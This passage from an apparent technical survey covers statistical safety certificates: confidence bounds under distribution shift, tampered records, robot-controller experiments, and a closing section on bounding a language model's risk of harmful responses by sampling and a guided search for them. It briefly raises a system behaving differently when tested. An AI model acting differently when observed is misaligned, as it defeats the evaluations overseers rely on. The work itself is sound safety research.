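Lu and Yi prove that the number of samples needed to certify safety grows with the number of pairs times the effective length of a run, divided by the square of the safety margin. The safety margin is the difference between a policy's true risk and the tolerated risk. With 1,000 pairs, an effective length of 50 and a margin of 1%, this formula gives 500 million, before constants and logarithms. A matching lower bound shows that, apart from those factors, no learner that must also find a nearly optimal policy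 can succeed with fewer samples on every problem of this kind.

In a test on a simulated power network with 14 connection points and one battery, the chance of exceeding the overload budget had to be at most 15%. With 1,500 samples per pair, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best permitted policy in all 60. The comparison method limited the average overload to 15% of the budget, which by Markov's inequality also keeps the chance of exceeding the budget to at most 15%. It returned no policy at any sample size up to 10,000, and even with perfect knowledge of the network it would have excluded the best policy. That exclusion would have reduced the return only slightly, from 4.464 to 4.455.

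The guarantee requires a simulator that can draw next states for any state-action pair, and a known limit on how many next states each pair can have. It covers only deterministic policies, and it assumes a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy among those with a valid certificate. Lu and Yi don't show that such a planner can run in reasonable time on large problems.

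## Proofs for use that differs from training

A confidence set accounts only for sampling error. As trials accumulate, its worst case approaches the risk under the training distribution P, even if the system is used in very different situations. To also cover the deployment distribution Q, the evaluator must assume a maximum distance between P and Q, called the shift radius ρ.

The ambiguity set then contains every distribution within ρ of at least one member of the confidence set C(D), and the bound u(D, ρ) is the highest risk in it. For every P,

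Pr(the risk under Q is at most u(D, ρ) for every Q within ρ of P) ≥ 1 − δ.

This holds because the ambiguity set contains every Q within ρ of P whenever C(D) contains P.

A full claim must also include the radius ρ, as in "with 95% confidence, the risk is at most 1.3% under every distribution within 0.01 of the training distribution". This claim does not include the probability that the deployment distribution is that close. If the evaluator estimates ρ from other data, using a method that errs with probability at most δ′, the union bound lowers the overall confidence to 1 − δ − δ′.

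### The worst shift for a single event

For many distances, the highest risk within the shift radius depends on P only through the risk p. Suppose the distance has the form

D(Q, P) = Σ P(i) f(Q(i)/P(i)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. These are the φ-divergences. Total variation has f(t) = |t − 1|/2, and the relative entropy of deployment to training, I(Q, P), has f(t) = t ln t. Write q for the risk under Q.

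Merging all unsafe outcomes into one and all safe outcomes into another cannot increase the distance, because the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Therefore

D(Q, P) ≥ p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the data-processing inequality for a yes-or-no event, and it rules out any q for which the right-hand side exceeds ρ. Every other q is possible, because multiplying the probability of each unsafe outcome by q/p and that of each safe outcome by (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives a distribution with risk q whose distance from P exactly equals the right-hand side.

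The same two steps work for a bounded density ratio, meaning that no event is more than B times as probable under Q as under P. The definition gives q ≤ Bp, and the reweighting attains this bound if Bp is at most 1. For all these distances, the largest possible q rises with p, so the evaluator can compute it at p = u. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used this reduction to a single yes-or-no variable for prediction sets, which list the possible labels of a new case.

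| Assumed shift | Worst case | u = 0.3% (1,000 clean trials) | u = 0.003% (100,000 clean trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.01 | u + 0.01 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Density ratio at most 2 | 2u | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Relative entropy of deployment to training at most 0.01 | largest q with I(q, u) ≤ 0.01 | 1.36% | 0.28% |

Running 100 times as many trials lowers the density-ratio bound by a factor of 100 and the relative-entropy bound by a factor of five, but hardly changes the total variation bound. Total variation allows situations that never occur in training to make up 1% of use, and testing under P can't show what the system does in them. The other two distances exclude such situations, which is a strong assumption for a robot moving to a new building. Swapping the arguments of relative entropy allows new situations again and raises the bound for 1,000 clean trials from 1.36%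 to 1.8%.

The reduction also exposes a weakness, since for one system and one event, assuming a density ratio of at most 2 amounts to assuming that the risk at most doubles. A shift radius is more informative when one log is used for many systems, because a single assumption about the situations then covers every system. In the earlier record of 500 deliveries, a total variation shift of 0.01 adds 0.02 to the radius of the L1 ball. This raises the bound on injuries from 7.5% to 8.5%, and the same enlarged ball gives a bound for any other way of scoring the outcomes.

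### Certificates under Hellinger shift

The reduction also works for the Hellinger distance. Its square is half the sum of (√P(i) − √Q(i))², so it lies between 0 and 1. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) used it to certify large neural networks in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*. Most earlier certificates relied on Wasserstein distances and needed smooth models, and the largest data set in their survey of such work was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their method needs only the mean and variance of a bounded loss, so the model can be a black box. They describe their certificates for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as the first non-vacuous ones.

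For an error rate p and a Hellinger radius ρ, their formula simplifies to

√q = (1 − ρ)(1 + ρ)√p + √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(1 − p),

as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √p. This is exactly the worst case that the one-dimensional reduction gives. With p = 0.3% and ρ = 0.1, q is 3.8%. For finite samples, Weber and colleagues bound the mean by Hoeffding's inequality and the variance separately. An evaluator with a yes-or-no record of rare events gets a tighter result by inserting the Clopper–Pearson limit for p.

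One test applied 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in a photograph data set and a set of reviews. The certificates held but were clearly loose, partly because a Hellinger ball also covers many shifts other than changes in the class mix. The certificate was quite tight in another test, where a classifier was trained on digits whose colour revealed the answer, then tested on a mix of these and digits with the colours swapped. A classifier that is always right on the first kind and always wrong on the second has an error of s when a share s of the images is swapped, and the formula gives exactly s.

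### Changes in the mix of groups

An evaluator who knows what will change can often get a tighter bound than one that covers a whole ball of distributions. Suppose a vehicle completes 1,000 drives without an unsafe event, 900 by day and 100 at night, and night drives make up exactly 10% of the training distribution. In use they will make up 30%. If the risk within each group stays the same, no event becomes more than three times as probable, so the bound rises from 0.3% for the training distribution to at most 0.9% in use.

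Separate limits for the two groups, each with half of δ, are 0.41% by day and 3.6% at night. Weighting them by the new shares gives 1.4%, which is looser than 0.9% because this calculation uses the highest risk that each group's own records allow. But the developer could have planned 500 drives by day and 500 at night. If all were clean, the limit would be 0.74% for each group and for any mix of the two, including driving only at night.

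Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, built protection of this kind into learning procedures that meet the definition of Thomas and colleagues. The new group shares may be known exactly or only within limits. In experiments on student data, the procedures had to avoid discriminating by sex even if the racial mix changed after deployment. Their guarantees held after the change, while those of standard procedures failed. When the rule against discrimination was disparate impact, this protection reduced accuracy somewhat and required more data. One version of the method uses Student's t-test, so its coverage is not guaranteed. Giguere also treats general shifts, assuming discrete observations to simplify the problem and allowing for uncertainty about the training distribution.

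### Why Wasserstein balls need more than a count

Under a Wasserstein distance, p no longer determines the worst case. Suppose two robots each have a risk of 0.3%, so yes-or-no records from them would look alike. For robot A, every safe situation is at least 1 metre from the nearest unsafe one. For robot B, 20% of situations are safe but within 1 centimetre of an unsafe one. A shift that moves situations by 1 centimetre on average can move at most 1% of the probability by a full metre, so A's risk rises to at most 1.3%. For B, the same shift can make the whole 20% unsafe with most of its allowance left, so the worst-case risk is above 20%.

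The evaluator therefore has to record near misses. This is simplest with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures the largest displacement instead of the average one. If this distance is at most β, every unsafe situation in use corresponds to a training situation within β of the unsafe region. The evaluator can count every trial within β of the unsafe region as unsafe and apply Clopper–Pearson to that count.

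*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a safety filter, software that overrides a controller when its plan looks too risky. The filter uses two policies. The nominal policy performs well but has no safety guarantee. The backup policy must bring the system into a known safe set and keep it there for good with probability at least 1 − α.

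At each time step, the filter considers M possible times for switching from the nominal policy to the backup. For each, it simulates N futures with random disturbances drawn from a nominal distribution. It gives every future a safety margin H, which is negative if the system enters the unsafe region or does not finish inside the safe set. The filter relies on two assumptions about the disturbances:

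- Their true distribution is within ∞-Wasserstein distance β of the nominal one.
- H changes by at most L for each unit of change in the disturbances. This is the Lipschitz assumption, and it has to hold only for disturbances within β of a failure.

Together they imply that, for every distribution in the ball,

Pr(H < 0) ≤ Pr(H ≤ Lβ under the nominal distribution).

The proof pairs each true disturbance sequence with a nominal one at most β away. If H is negative for the true sequence, the Lipschitz assumption implies that H is at most Lβ for the nominal one. Every failing sequence is therefore paired with one in the enlarged failure set, so that set is at least as probable under the nominal distribution as failure is under the true one.

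The filter counts the futures with H ≤ Lβ and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound. For each of the M switching times, it uses confidence (1 − δ)^(1/M), which corrects for choosing among them when the simulations are independent. It picks the latest switching time whose bound is at most (ε − α)/(1 − α), or keeps the previous plan if there is none. By the theorem, with confidence 1 − δ, a newly accepted plan keeps the system safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. The threshold follows from multiplying the two chances of success, since (1 − (ε − α)/(1 − α))(1 − α) = 1 − ε.

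That confidence applies to a single call of the filter. Cherenson and colleagues note that a guarantee for a whole run would require smaller values of ε and δ as the run goes on, and so more caution. The confidence also covers only the error from simulating finitely many futures, which more computing can reduce. β accounts for all uncertainty about the real disturbances, and they suggest treating it as a tuning parameter when its value is unknown.

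All the tests were simulations. In the test of the theorem, a simple vehicle that cannot stop had to avoid two obstacles. The filter's choice met the safety limit in 94% to 100% of the 100 trials at each setting, compared with the 90% that the theorem guarantees. The nominal distribution was made by moving each sample of the true distribution a distance β in a random direction. The test therefore satisfied the assumption about β by construction, and random directions are unlikely to be the worst ones.

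In complete runs with the same vehicle, the filter kept 24 of 25 runs safe, while the best of four other methods kept 7 safe. The unsafe counts for two of those methods include runs in which the solver found no solution. With one failure in 25 runs, the upper limit on the filter's risk of failure per run is still 17.6%.

The other two tests used more realistic models. A racing car completed 92% of 50 half laps with the filter and 76% without it, and an F-16 fighter jet flew safely through a canyon in 88% of 50 flights with the filter, compared with 40% without it. In both tests, Cherenson and colleagues set L by hand and used backup policies that they had not formally verified, so the theorem does not cover these systems as tested. The results are still evidence that the filter is useful. For the jet, ε was set at 5%, but ε does not limit the risk of a flight, and 12% of the flights with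 the filter failed.

### Can data determine the radius?

The main objection to all these bounds is that training data alone cannot determine the radius. Suppose two deployments share a training distribution, but one is identical to training and the other consists entirely of unsafe situations. Their training data have the same distribution, so any rule that computes ρ from those data alone must return the same radius for both. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" if the learner has only training data. The objection applies equally to a move from simulator to reality, or to a system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

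Sutter and colleagues respond by using partial knowledge of the deployment distribution. In one example, a study of heart disease has too many older men, but the developer knows that the population's average age is between 40 and 45. They select the distribution closest to P in relative entropy among those that agree with this knowledge, then put a second relative-entropy ball around its estimate to cover sampling error. In the driving example, if the developer knew only that 30% of drives are at night, the method would change the weight of each group but not the risk within it. The guarantee applies to the selected distribution, so it does not cover a real population that has the right average age but differs from that distribution in some other way.

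One can also estimate the distance from unlabelled deployment data, which record the situations but not the outcomes. Weber and colleagues say that this is possible in principle when only the situations change, but that it is largely an open problem in realistic cases. It is much easier when there are only a few possible situations, and no radius is needed. A log of how often people and spills occur in the new warehouse gives a confidence set for Q directly, and therefore a bound for every controller whose behaviour in each situation is known. But one cannot tell from such a log whether worn brakes have made the same situations more dangerous.

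Cauchois and colleagues instead search the validation data for large subsets on which prediction sets miss the true label too often, then choose a radius big enough to correct this. They tested the method on new versions of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had assembled by following the original procedures. Standard prediction sets that should miss 5% of labels missed 12% on the new CIFAR-10 images, and those that should miss 10% missed 20% on the new ImageNet images. Sets built with the estimated radius contained the true label more often in every case. Cauchois and colleagues still call their method heuristic and say the right level of robustness is an open question.

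By the data-processing inequality, the rise from 5% to 12% in their figures requires a density ratio of at least 2.4. A ratio of 2, which looked generous in the table above, would have been too small to cover even a deliberate attempt to reproduce the same data. A shift can also exceed the assumed radius without doing harm. In tests on regression data, Cauchois and colleagues assumed a chi-squared distance of 0.01, and average coverage stayed above its target on five of the nine data sets even though the actual distances ranged from 0.02 to 3.65. A worst-case radius is necessary only if the shift moves probability towards the failures.

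### Limiting the shift by design

A developer who causes the shift can also limit it. When a new policy replaces an old one, the environment may stay the same while the actions change. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, require that the new policy never choose an action with more than a times the probability that the old policy gives it. The probability of a run is a product of factors for the starting state, the actions and the transitions, and only the factors for actions differ between the policies. Over T steps, no run can become more than aᵀ times as probable, so

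risk of the new policy ≤ aᵀ × risk of the old policy.

This is a density-ratio bound with B = aᵀ. The software enforces the limit at every step by replacing forbidden action probabilities with the nearest permitted ones, so the developer knows the radius before the new policy runs. The bound assumes that the starting states and the environment's responses keep the same distributions, but another version of the theorem allows them to change within separate ratio limits.

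The exponent makes the bound very loose. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard, about 10,000 runs of the old policy bounded its risk at 0.9%. Cloete and colleagues reduced the control frequency tenfold to keep T down to 21, but the bound computed in advance for a new policy still reached 100% at a ratio of only about 1.25. Bounds computed from 1,000 actual runs of the new policies stayed near 2.5% over the same range. At a ratio of 1.12, the robot reached its goal only 2.1% sooner, while the advance bound rose elevenfold to about 10%. The method can justify a cautious first trial of a new policy, after which direct tests give a far tighter bound.

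### Reporting the largest tolerable shift

An evaluator who cannot justify a particular radius can instead report the largest shift for which the bound stays within the tolerated risk. With u = 0.3% and a tolerated risk of 1%, that limit is a total variation distance of 0.007, a density ratio of 3.3 or a relative entropy of 0.005, depending on how shift is measured. Cauchois and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for prediction sets, where each threshold corresponds to the largest radius it covers.

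This approach requires no assumption about the deployment distribution, but someone still has to judge whether the stated shift is plausible. The shift is easiest to judge when it is expressed as a density ratio. People who know a warehouse can discuss whether the situations in which the robot fails might become more than 3.3 times as common at a new site, but few could say whether a relative entropy of 0.005 is large.

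### Altered records

A record that has been tampered with is no longer a random sample from the training distribution. Suppose an adversary can change up to m of the n recorded indicators after seeing all of them. If the altered record shows k unsafe trials, the true record had at most k + m. The Clopper–Pearson bound rises with the count, so the bound for k + m is at least the bound for the true record, and it holds with confidence 1 − δ whatever the adversary did. For a record of 1,000 trials that shows none unsafe, allowing for m = 5 changes raises the bound from 0.30% to about 1.05%.

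No lower value would be valid for that clean record, because a system with a risk just below 1.05% has five or fewer unsafe trials in slightly more than 5% of data sets, and the adversary can erase all the unsafe trials in each of those data sets. Similarly, an evaluator who planned 1,000 trials but finds only 995 results should count the missing five as unsafe unless she knows that the losses were unrelated to the outcomes.

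For records with several possible outcomes, changing m of n records moves the observed frequencies by at most 2m/n in L1 distance. Allowing for five altered records among the 500 deliveries adds 0.02 to the radius of the ball and raises the bound on injuries to 8.5%, the same as for a total variation shift of 0.01.

Collecting more data helps only if the number of records the adversary can alter does not grow with it. With 100,000 apparently clean trials and at most five altered records, the bound is about 0.01%. If the adversary can instead alter 0.5% of all records (500 in this case), the bound is 0.54%, and it stays above 0.5% no matter how many more trials are run.

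## Experiments with learned controllers

Experiments can test whether a simulator or robot meets a proof's assumptions, and can measure how far the resulting bound lies above the true risk and how many trials the bound requires. They add little evidence that the proof is correct. If Clopper–Pearson bounds from simulated runs fell below the true risk more often than the theorem allows, the likely cause would be a programming error or dependence between runs rather than a flaw in the theorem.

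### How a coverage experiment works

To check a confidence level, researchers fix a controller, then repeatedly collect n new runs and compute the bound from them. They estimate the true risk from a separate, much larger batch of runs. The coverage is the share of bounds at least as high as that estimate. Vincent and colleagues set δ at 20%, computed 1,000 bounds from 100 runs each and used 10,000 runs to estimate the risk, so each check took 110,000 simulated runs.

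This design works well for common failures. A thousand bounds measure a coverage of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points, and 10,000 reference runs measure a risk of 10% to within about 0.6 points. But a controller with a risk of 0.1% fails only about ten times in 10,000 runs, so the estimate of its risk is uncertain by more than half its value. Measuring that risk to within a twentieth of its value would take about 1.5 million runs. Evaluators therefore depend mainly on the proof for the low risks that matter most in safety work.

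A δ of 20% also makes the bounds tighter than they would be in a safety case. Ten failures in 100 runs, for example, give a bound of 13.4% at 80% confidence and 16.4% at 95%.

### Bounds from simulated runs

In 2023, Vincent and colleagues ran experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is standard in robot learning. They simulated a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah, a swimmer, and the four-legged Ant. Each controller was a fixed sequence of 20 actions found by random search, so it was optimised but was not a neural network. Only the starting position varied randomly between runs. The Ant never failed with the simulator's default amount of randomness, so they tripled that amount to test the failure bound.

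Coverage was at least 80% in all four checks. The bounds on the failure probability and on a cost quantile (the cost that 70% of runs stay below) were quite tight, while those on average costs were loose. At this sample size, Anderson's bound on the average cost moves the best 9% of runs to the highest possible cost. The corresponding bound on the average over the worst 30% of runs gives almost 30% of the weight to the highest possible cost. Both shares shrink only in proportion to 1/√n as the number of runs n grows.

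Vincent and colleagues also tested using the bound to decide whether to accept a controller. They generated 20 controllers with random actions, ran each one ten times, and accepted it if the bound on its risk was at most 30%. They repeated this 1,000 times per controller. Controllers with a risk above 30% passed less than 20% of the time, as the theorem requires. But ten runs are too few to reliably accept good controllers. A controller passes only if it fails at most once, so one with a risk of 20% passes just 38% of the time. With 100 runs, it would pass 91% of the time.

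### Breaking an assumption on purpose

None of those checks could have failed badly, because the runs were independent and came from the same simulator as the reference batch. Other experiments in the same paper deliberately violate an assumption and measure how much worse the results get.

In one experiment, Vincent and colleagues prepared 20 action sequences with which a simulated robot hand could turn an egg. They ran each sequence 30 times with random values of the egg's density and friction, then picked the one with the lowest upper bound on its 70% cost quantile. If each bound has 80% confidence and is not corrected for this selection, the chosen sequence's bound has a confidence of only 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, in the worst case, where all 20 sequences are equally good. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound fell short of 80% confidence and the corrected one did not. The correction only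 moved each sequence's bound from the seventh-highest of its 30 costs to the fourth-highest.

Another experiment tested the bounds when the simulator differs from reality. The theorems assume that the simulator reproduces the robot's true behaviour exactly, including the engineers' uncertainty about it, and that the runs are independent. Vincent and colleagues violated the first assumption by computing bounds with one amount of randomness in the starting position and checking them against runs with another. If the real risk exceeds the simulated risk by at most α, adding α to the bound restores its confidence. They tried values of α up to 15 percentage points on the Ant, and the corrected bound kept its confidence whenever the actual increase in risk was within α. For the Half Cheetah, they instead predicted how much confidence an uncorrected bound would lose. The measured confidence was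 always at least as high as predicted, and well above it when the change made high costs rarer.

The "reality" in these tests was the same simulator with one setting changed, so Vincent and colleagues could measure the shift and compare it with the allowance. They point out that a more precise bound is more sensitive to a shift, which applies equally to hardware. Suppose a controller has a risk of 0.1% in simulation and 0.5% in reality. A 95% bound from 1,000 simulated runs is below 0.5% when at most one run fails. This happens 74% of the time, so the bound is true for the real robot only 26% of the time. With 10,000 simulated runs, it is almost never true.

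### A bound for a family of starting distributions

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, try to cover such shifts from the start. They test ten MuJoCo robots with neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Their bound concerns the average reward in a run instead of an unsafe event. For each robot, they train three small neural networks to predict the reward from the starting state. The highest and lowest predictions form an interval, which is wide when the predictions differ greatly. They find the starting state with the widest interval using Sherlock, a program that can find a small network's maximum over a whole region. They then sample 200 runs around that state, retrain the networks, and repeat this 20 times, for a total of 4,200 runs including an initial batch.

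The theorem guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of runs fall outside a slightly widened interval. This holds for every distribution in which a share 1 − α of starting states comes from a mixture over the explored regions and the remaining share α comes from anywhere. The 5% is a tolerated risk, and the theorem has no confidence parameter δ. Its proof assumes that training has exactly minimised a loss under the worst distributions in the family. Training on 4,200 runs can't ensure that, so the guarantee relies more on experimental evidence than a binomial bound does.

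Dutta and colleagues used the intervals to compute a single reward threshold for each robot, then checked it on 20,000 new runs with starting states drawn uniformly from the allowed states. For every robot, at least 99.1% of the runs exceeded the threshold, compared with the guaranteed 95%. The threshold's usefulness depends on a tuning parameter. For Half Cheetah, three values of this parameter gave thresholds of 4.0, 9.1 and 8.7, and at least 99.8% of runs exceeded each of them.

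The comparison with conformal prediction is less clear-cut. In the test labelled out-of-distribution, Dutta and colleagues calibrated the conformal intervals on the explored regions, then drew starting states uniformly from the whole range. Ordinary conformal intervals contained less than 95% of the rewards for six of the ten robots, with a low of 91%, while the neural-network intervals contained at least 99%. But the new method is designed to cover a family of distributions that includes the uniform one, so the test violates only the baseline's assumptions. A robust version of conformal prediction with a shift radius of 0.02 also reached 95% for all ten robots. Its intervals were narrower than the neural-network intervals for seven of them, and 35 times narrower for an inverted pendulum. The robust version requires the user to choose the radius, while the method of Dutta and colleagues avoids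 this choice by fixing the family.

Simply counting failures could have given a similar guarantee. In the worst case above, about 180 of 20,000 runs fell below the threshold, so the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0% for uniform starting states. If up to 4% of starting states may come from anywhere, and all of those runs might fail, the limit rises to 5.0%. Counting takes nearly five times as many runs but requires no assumption about how well the training went.

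### Three controllers that avoid harm and often miss the goal

The most recent of these experiments is in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, September 2026). Randomised smoothing adds noise to a system so that a small change in its input or output can alter its behaviour only slightly. Khilji and colleagues trained three controllers, for 10 million steps each, to guide a simulated robot to a goal without touching hazards. At every step, their software adds noise to the controller's chosen action and executes the first noisy action that passes a simple check. They tested each controller with one and with four noisy candidates per step, with 256 runs in each of the six settings.

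A run counted as safe if the robot incurred no safety cost before it reached the goal or 500 steps had passed. Between 187 and 211 runs per setting were safe, so the measured risk ranged from 17.6% to 27.0%. The upper bounds, which hold for all six settings together with 99.9% confidence, ranged from 30.6% to 40.0%. Khilji and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality because they had fixed the 256 starting layouts in advance, and some layouts are riskier than others. A 1956 theorem by Hoeffding allows the exact binomial limit in this case too, which would lower the range of upper bounds to about 27% to 38%.

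Covering an adversary who shifts the intended actions by a total of at most 0.02 (the square root of the summed squares of the shifts at each step) raises the bounds by about four points, to between 34.3% and 44.0%. Spread evenly over 500 steps, this shift is 0.0009 per step, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Khilji and colleagues tested one pattern of shifts, always against the controller's intended action. The number of safe runs changed by between −7 and +4. This is consistent with the theorem but is a weak test of it, since nothing suggests that this pattern was the worst one.

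The certificate is loose, but a more troubling problem is that it counts a run as safe even if the robot never reaches the goal. Only 59 to 107 of the 256 runs in each setting (23% to 42%) reached the goal safely, and time ran out in 59% of the safe runs across all six settings. A robot that stood still in a harmless spot would pass every time, which is why GS and colleagues count a failed task as a 1. An earlier study by Khilji and colleagues required the robot to reach the goal before incurring any cost, and it could not certify a 50% success rate. They then ran a small pilot and changed the event being certified. The final evaluation used new starting layouts, so the change doesn't invalidate the statistics, and they state that the result does not establish task completion. On the final data, the same method would have guaranteed safe arrival in only 10% to 29% of runs.

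The paper also shows how a certificate can be false when software discards some noisy candidates. The standard smoothing proof needs each decision's share of all candidates, including the discarded ones. If the software discards nine in ten, and nine in ten of the rest favour one decision, that decision's share is about 9%, but computing it from the accepted candidates alone gives 90%. For 448 states of a navigation task, Khilji and colleagues calculated how far the intended action could move before the most likely decision changed. The certificates based on accepted candidates overstated this distance in all 448 cases. The corrected ones never did, and the median certificate was 77% of the true distance. The true distance is rarely available for such a comparison, and it could be calculated here only because the probabilities had exact formulas.

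### Layouts and runs

The certificates of Khilji and colleagues apply to an even mixture of 256 specific layouts. More runs on those layouts would narrow the bound on their average risk but would give no information about other layouts. To cover new layouts, an evaluator has to treat the layouts, as well as the runs, as a random sample.

Suppose a tester draws 100 layouts at random and runs the controller 1,000 times on each without a failure. The union bound gives 97.5% confidence that the risk of failure per run is at most 0.83% on all 100 layouts. We can also be 97.5% confident that at most 3.6% of all possible layouts are riskier than the riskiest of the 100. Combining these results gives 95% confidence that at most 3.6% of all possible layouts have a risk above 0.83%. More runs per layout would lower the 0.83% limit, but only more layouts would lower the 3.6% limit.

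If a simulator can generate layouts freely, running each one once is much better than repeating runs on the same layouts. After 100,000 clean runs on 100,000 random layouts, the average risk is at most 0.003%. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.36% of layouts can have a risk above 0.83%. That is a tenth of the previous share for the same number of runs. Repeated runs make sense when layouts are scarce, as with real buildings, or when the evaluator needs a separate limit for each layout.

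### Certified in simulation, then tested on hardware

Only one of these studies put its certified controllers on physical machines. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (August 2026), Curcio, Cao and Caccamo trained neural controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a small four-rotor drone. Training starts from a region of states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe if an approximate linear model of the machine is correct. The method trains a neural controller on runs from that region, then verifies it on fresh random runs. It adds any failures to the training set and resumes training. Once the controller passes verification, the method enlarges the region and repeats the process.

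The final controllers passed at ε = δ = 1%. With a fixed sample size, passing at that level requires 459 runs without a failure. Four controllers trained by standard reinforcement-learning methods all failed the same verification. On the enlarged regions, they violated the safety limits in 7% to 20% of runs with the cart and 15% to 54% with the drone.

Curcio and colleagues report that their regions are 6.14 times as large as the original, provably safe region for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. These are ratios of volume, and the cart's state has four dimensions while the drone's has twelve, so both regions grew by about 57% per dimension. After this growth, the certificate could miss failures in the original region, which is only 1/224, or 0.45%, of the drone's enlarged region. A controller that failed from every state in the original region could still have a total risk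 below 1%. That region includes the states near a steady hover, where a drone may spend much of its time. To guard against this problem, Curcio and colleagues tested the original region separately and found no violations there.

Repeating the verification weakens the stated confidence, because each attempt gives an unsafe controller up to a 1% chance of passing and the method continues until one passes. If 50 successive controllers each had a risk just above 1%, the chance that at least one passed would be about 39%. Testing the finished controller once on fresh runs would fix this, as would using a stricter δ for each later attempt. For example, δ could be 0.01/(i(i + 1)) for attempt i, since these values add up to at most 1%. The 50th attempt would then need 1,239 clean runs instead of 459.

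Curcio and colleagues compared the linear controller and two neural controllers, one of them trained with added noise, on a real cart. They started the cart from three positions, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. Both neural controllers had passed verification, but the noise-trained one settled within 58 to 86 time steps, while the other took 699 to 1,000. The linear controller failed when the fan was on. This doesn't contradict its mathematical proof, which assumed a model without wind.

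Controllers from the first stage of training are the best evidence that a certificate may not transfer. They had also passed verification, on the original region, but the cart controller trained without noise failed to stabilise, and neither drone controller could complete its course in a more detailed simulator, where one crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer and can serve as a measure of readiness. That may be right, but the final controllers had also trained for longer and on more varied states, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the region's size. It also covers only two machines.

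### Coverage, looseness and match

| Study | Runs behind each bound | Certified | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues, failures of the Ant | 100 | Bound true at least 80% of the time | True at least 80% of the time in 1,000 repetitions |
| Dutta and colleagues, ten robots | 4,200 | At most 5% of runs below a reward threshold | 0% to 0.9% of 20,000 new runs |
| Khilji and colleagues, three controllers | 256 | Risk of at most 30.6% to 40.0% | 17.6% to 27.0% in the same runs |
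| Curcio and colleagues, cart and drone | 459 would suffice | Risk of at most 1% | No failures in simulation, no failure rate on hardware |

Only Vincent and colleagues computed the same bound many times, so only they measured coverage as this report defines it. Dutta and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of runs that fell within a single bound. That share shows whether the bound held for each robot, but not how often the method would produce a false bound. Khilji and colleagues and Curcio and colleagues issued their certificates once, so only the proofs support their confidence levels.

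The bounds are loose for different reasons. For Khilji and colleagues, the main reason is that they require 99.9% confidence from only 256 runs, and more runs would tighten the bound. For Dutta and colleagues, the bound has to cover a whole family of distributions. The bounds of Vincent and colleagues on average cost must allow for a worst cost that no run came near. When no run fails, as in the experiments of Curcio and colleagues, we can't tell how loose the bound is, because the true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 1%.

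In the three simulation-only studies, the certified and tested distributions matched because the researchers had chosen both. The fan was the only unmodelled disturbance, and nobody measured how far it moved the distribution.

### What it would take to certify the hardware

Simulated runs alone can't determine the α that Vincent and colleagues add to the bound, just as training data can't determine a shift radius. To estimate α for a controller, an engineer has to measure its risk on hardware, and those runs already bound the real risk. Simulated runs therefore don't improve the bound unless knowledge of the physics or experience with similar machines limits α beforehand. They remain useful for finding faults and choosing which controller to test.

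Vincent and colleagues note that their theorems apply equally if every "simulation" is a run on a physical robot. This is practical for a machine like the cart. A run of 1,000 time steps at 50 steps per second lasts 20 seconds, so 459 runs take about two and a half hours, plus the time to reset the cart to random positions and speeds. If none failed, the engineers could claim with 99% confidence that the real machine's risk of failure is at most 1%, for that distribution of starting states and the conditions in that laboratory. With six successful runs, one for each combination of starting position and fan setting, they could claim only that the risk is at most 39%, with 95% confidence, even if the runs were a random sample of the conditions in use.

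## Experiments with language models and tool-using agents

A language model is easier to test than a drone because each trial takes seconds and nothing has to be physically reset. But no sensor records whether text is harmful, so a person or another program has to judge each output, and every bound on the model's risk depends on those judgments.

### One prompt, many responses

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri and three co-authors sample many responses to a single prompt. A harm classifier, which can be a list of forbidden words, a trained neural network or a human moderator, labels each response as safe or unsafe. The resulting bound covers the model's random choice of words after that one prompt.

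One experiment computed 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the same model and prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The model gave no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a certificate has to state the temperature it applies to.

At 0.7, the lower limit of the interval was zero. The lower limit is the smallest risk consistent with the record, and a model with no risk would always produce a clean record. More clean responses reduce the upper limit but cannot raise the lower limit above zero. A single harmful response would raise it, but if the risk is one in a million, it takes about a million responses on average to see the first one.

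### Searching for harmful responses

Nazeri and colleagues compute a positive lower bound on the risk of a harmful response without having to sample one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible responses therefore form a tree, and the probability of any partial response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Once a partial response is harmful, all its continuations count as harmful too, so the search adds the probability of the whole branch and stops exploring it. The branches do not overlap, so their total cannot exceed the true risk. The bound needs no confidence level because it involves no sampling.

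The tree of possible responses is far too large to search completely. The search is guided by a "harmful" direction, found by comparing the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. It favours probable partial responses whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less and the lower bound is smaller but still true.

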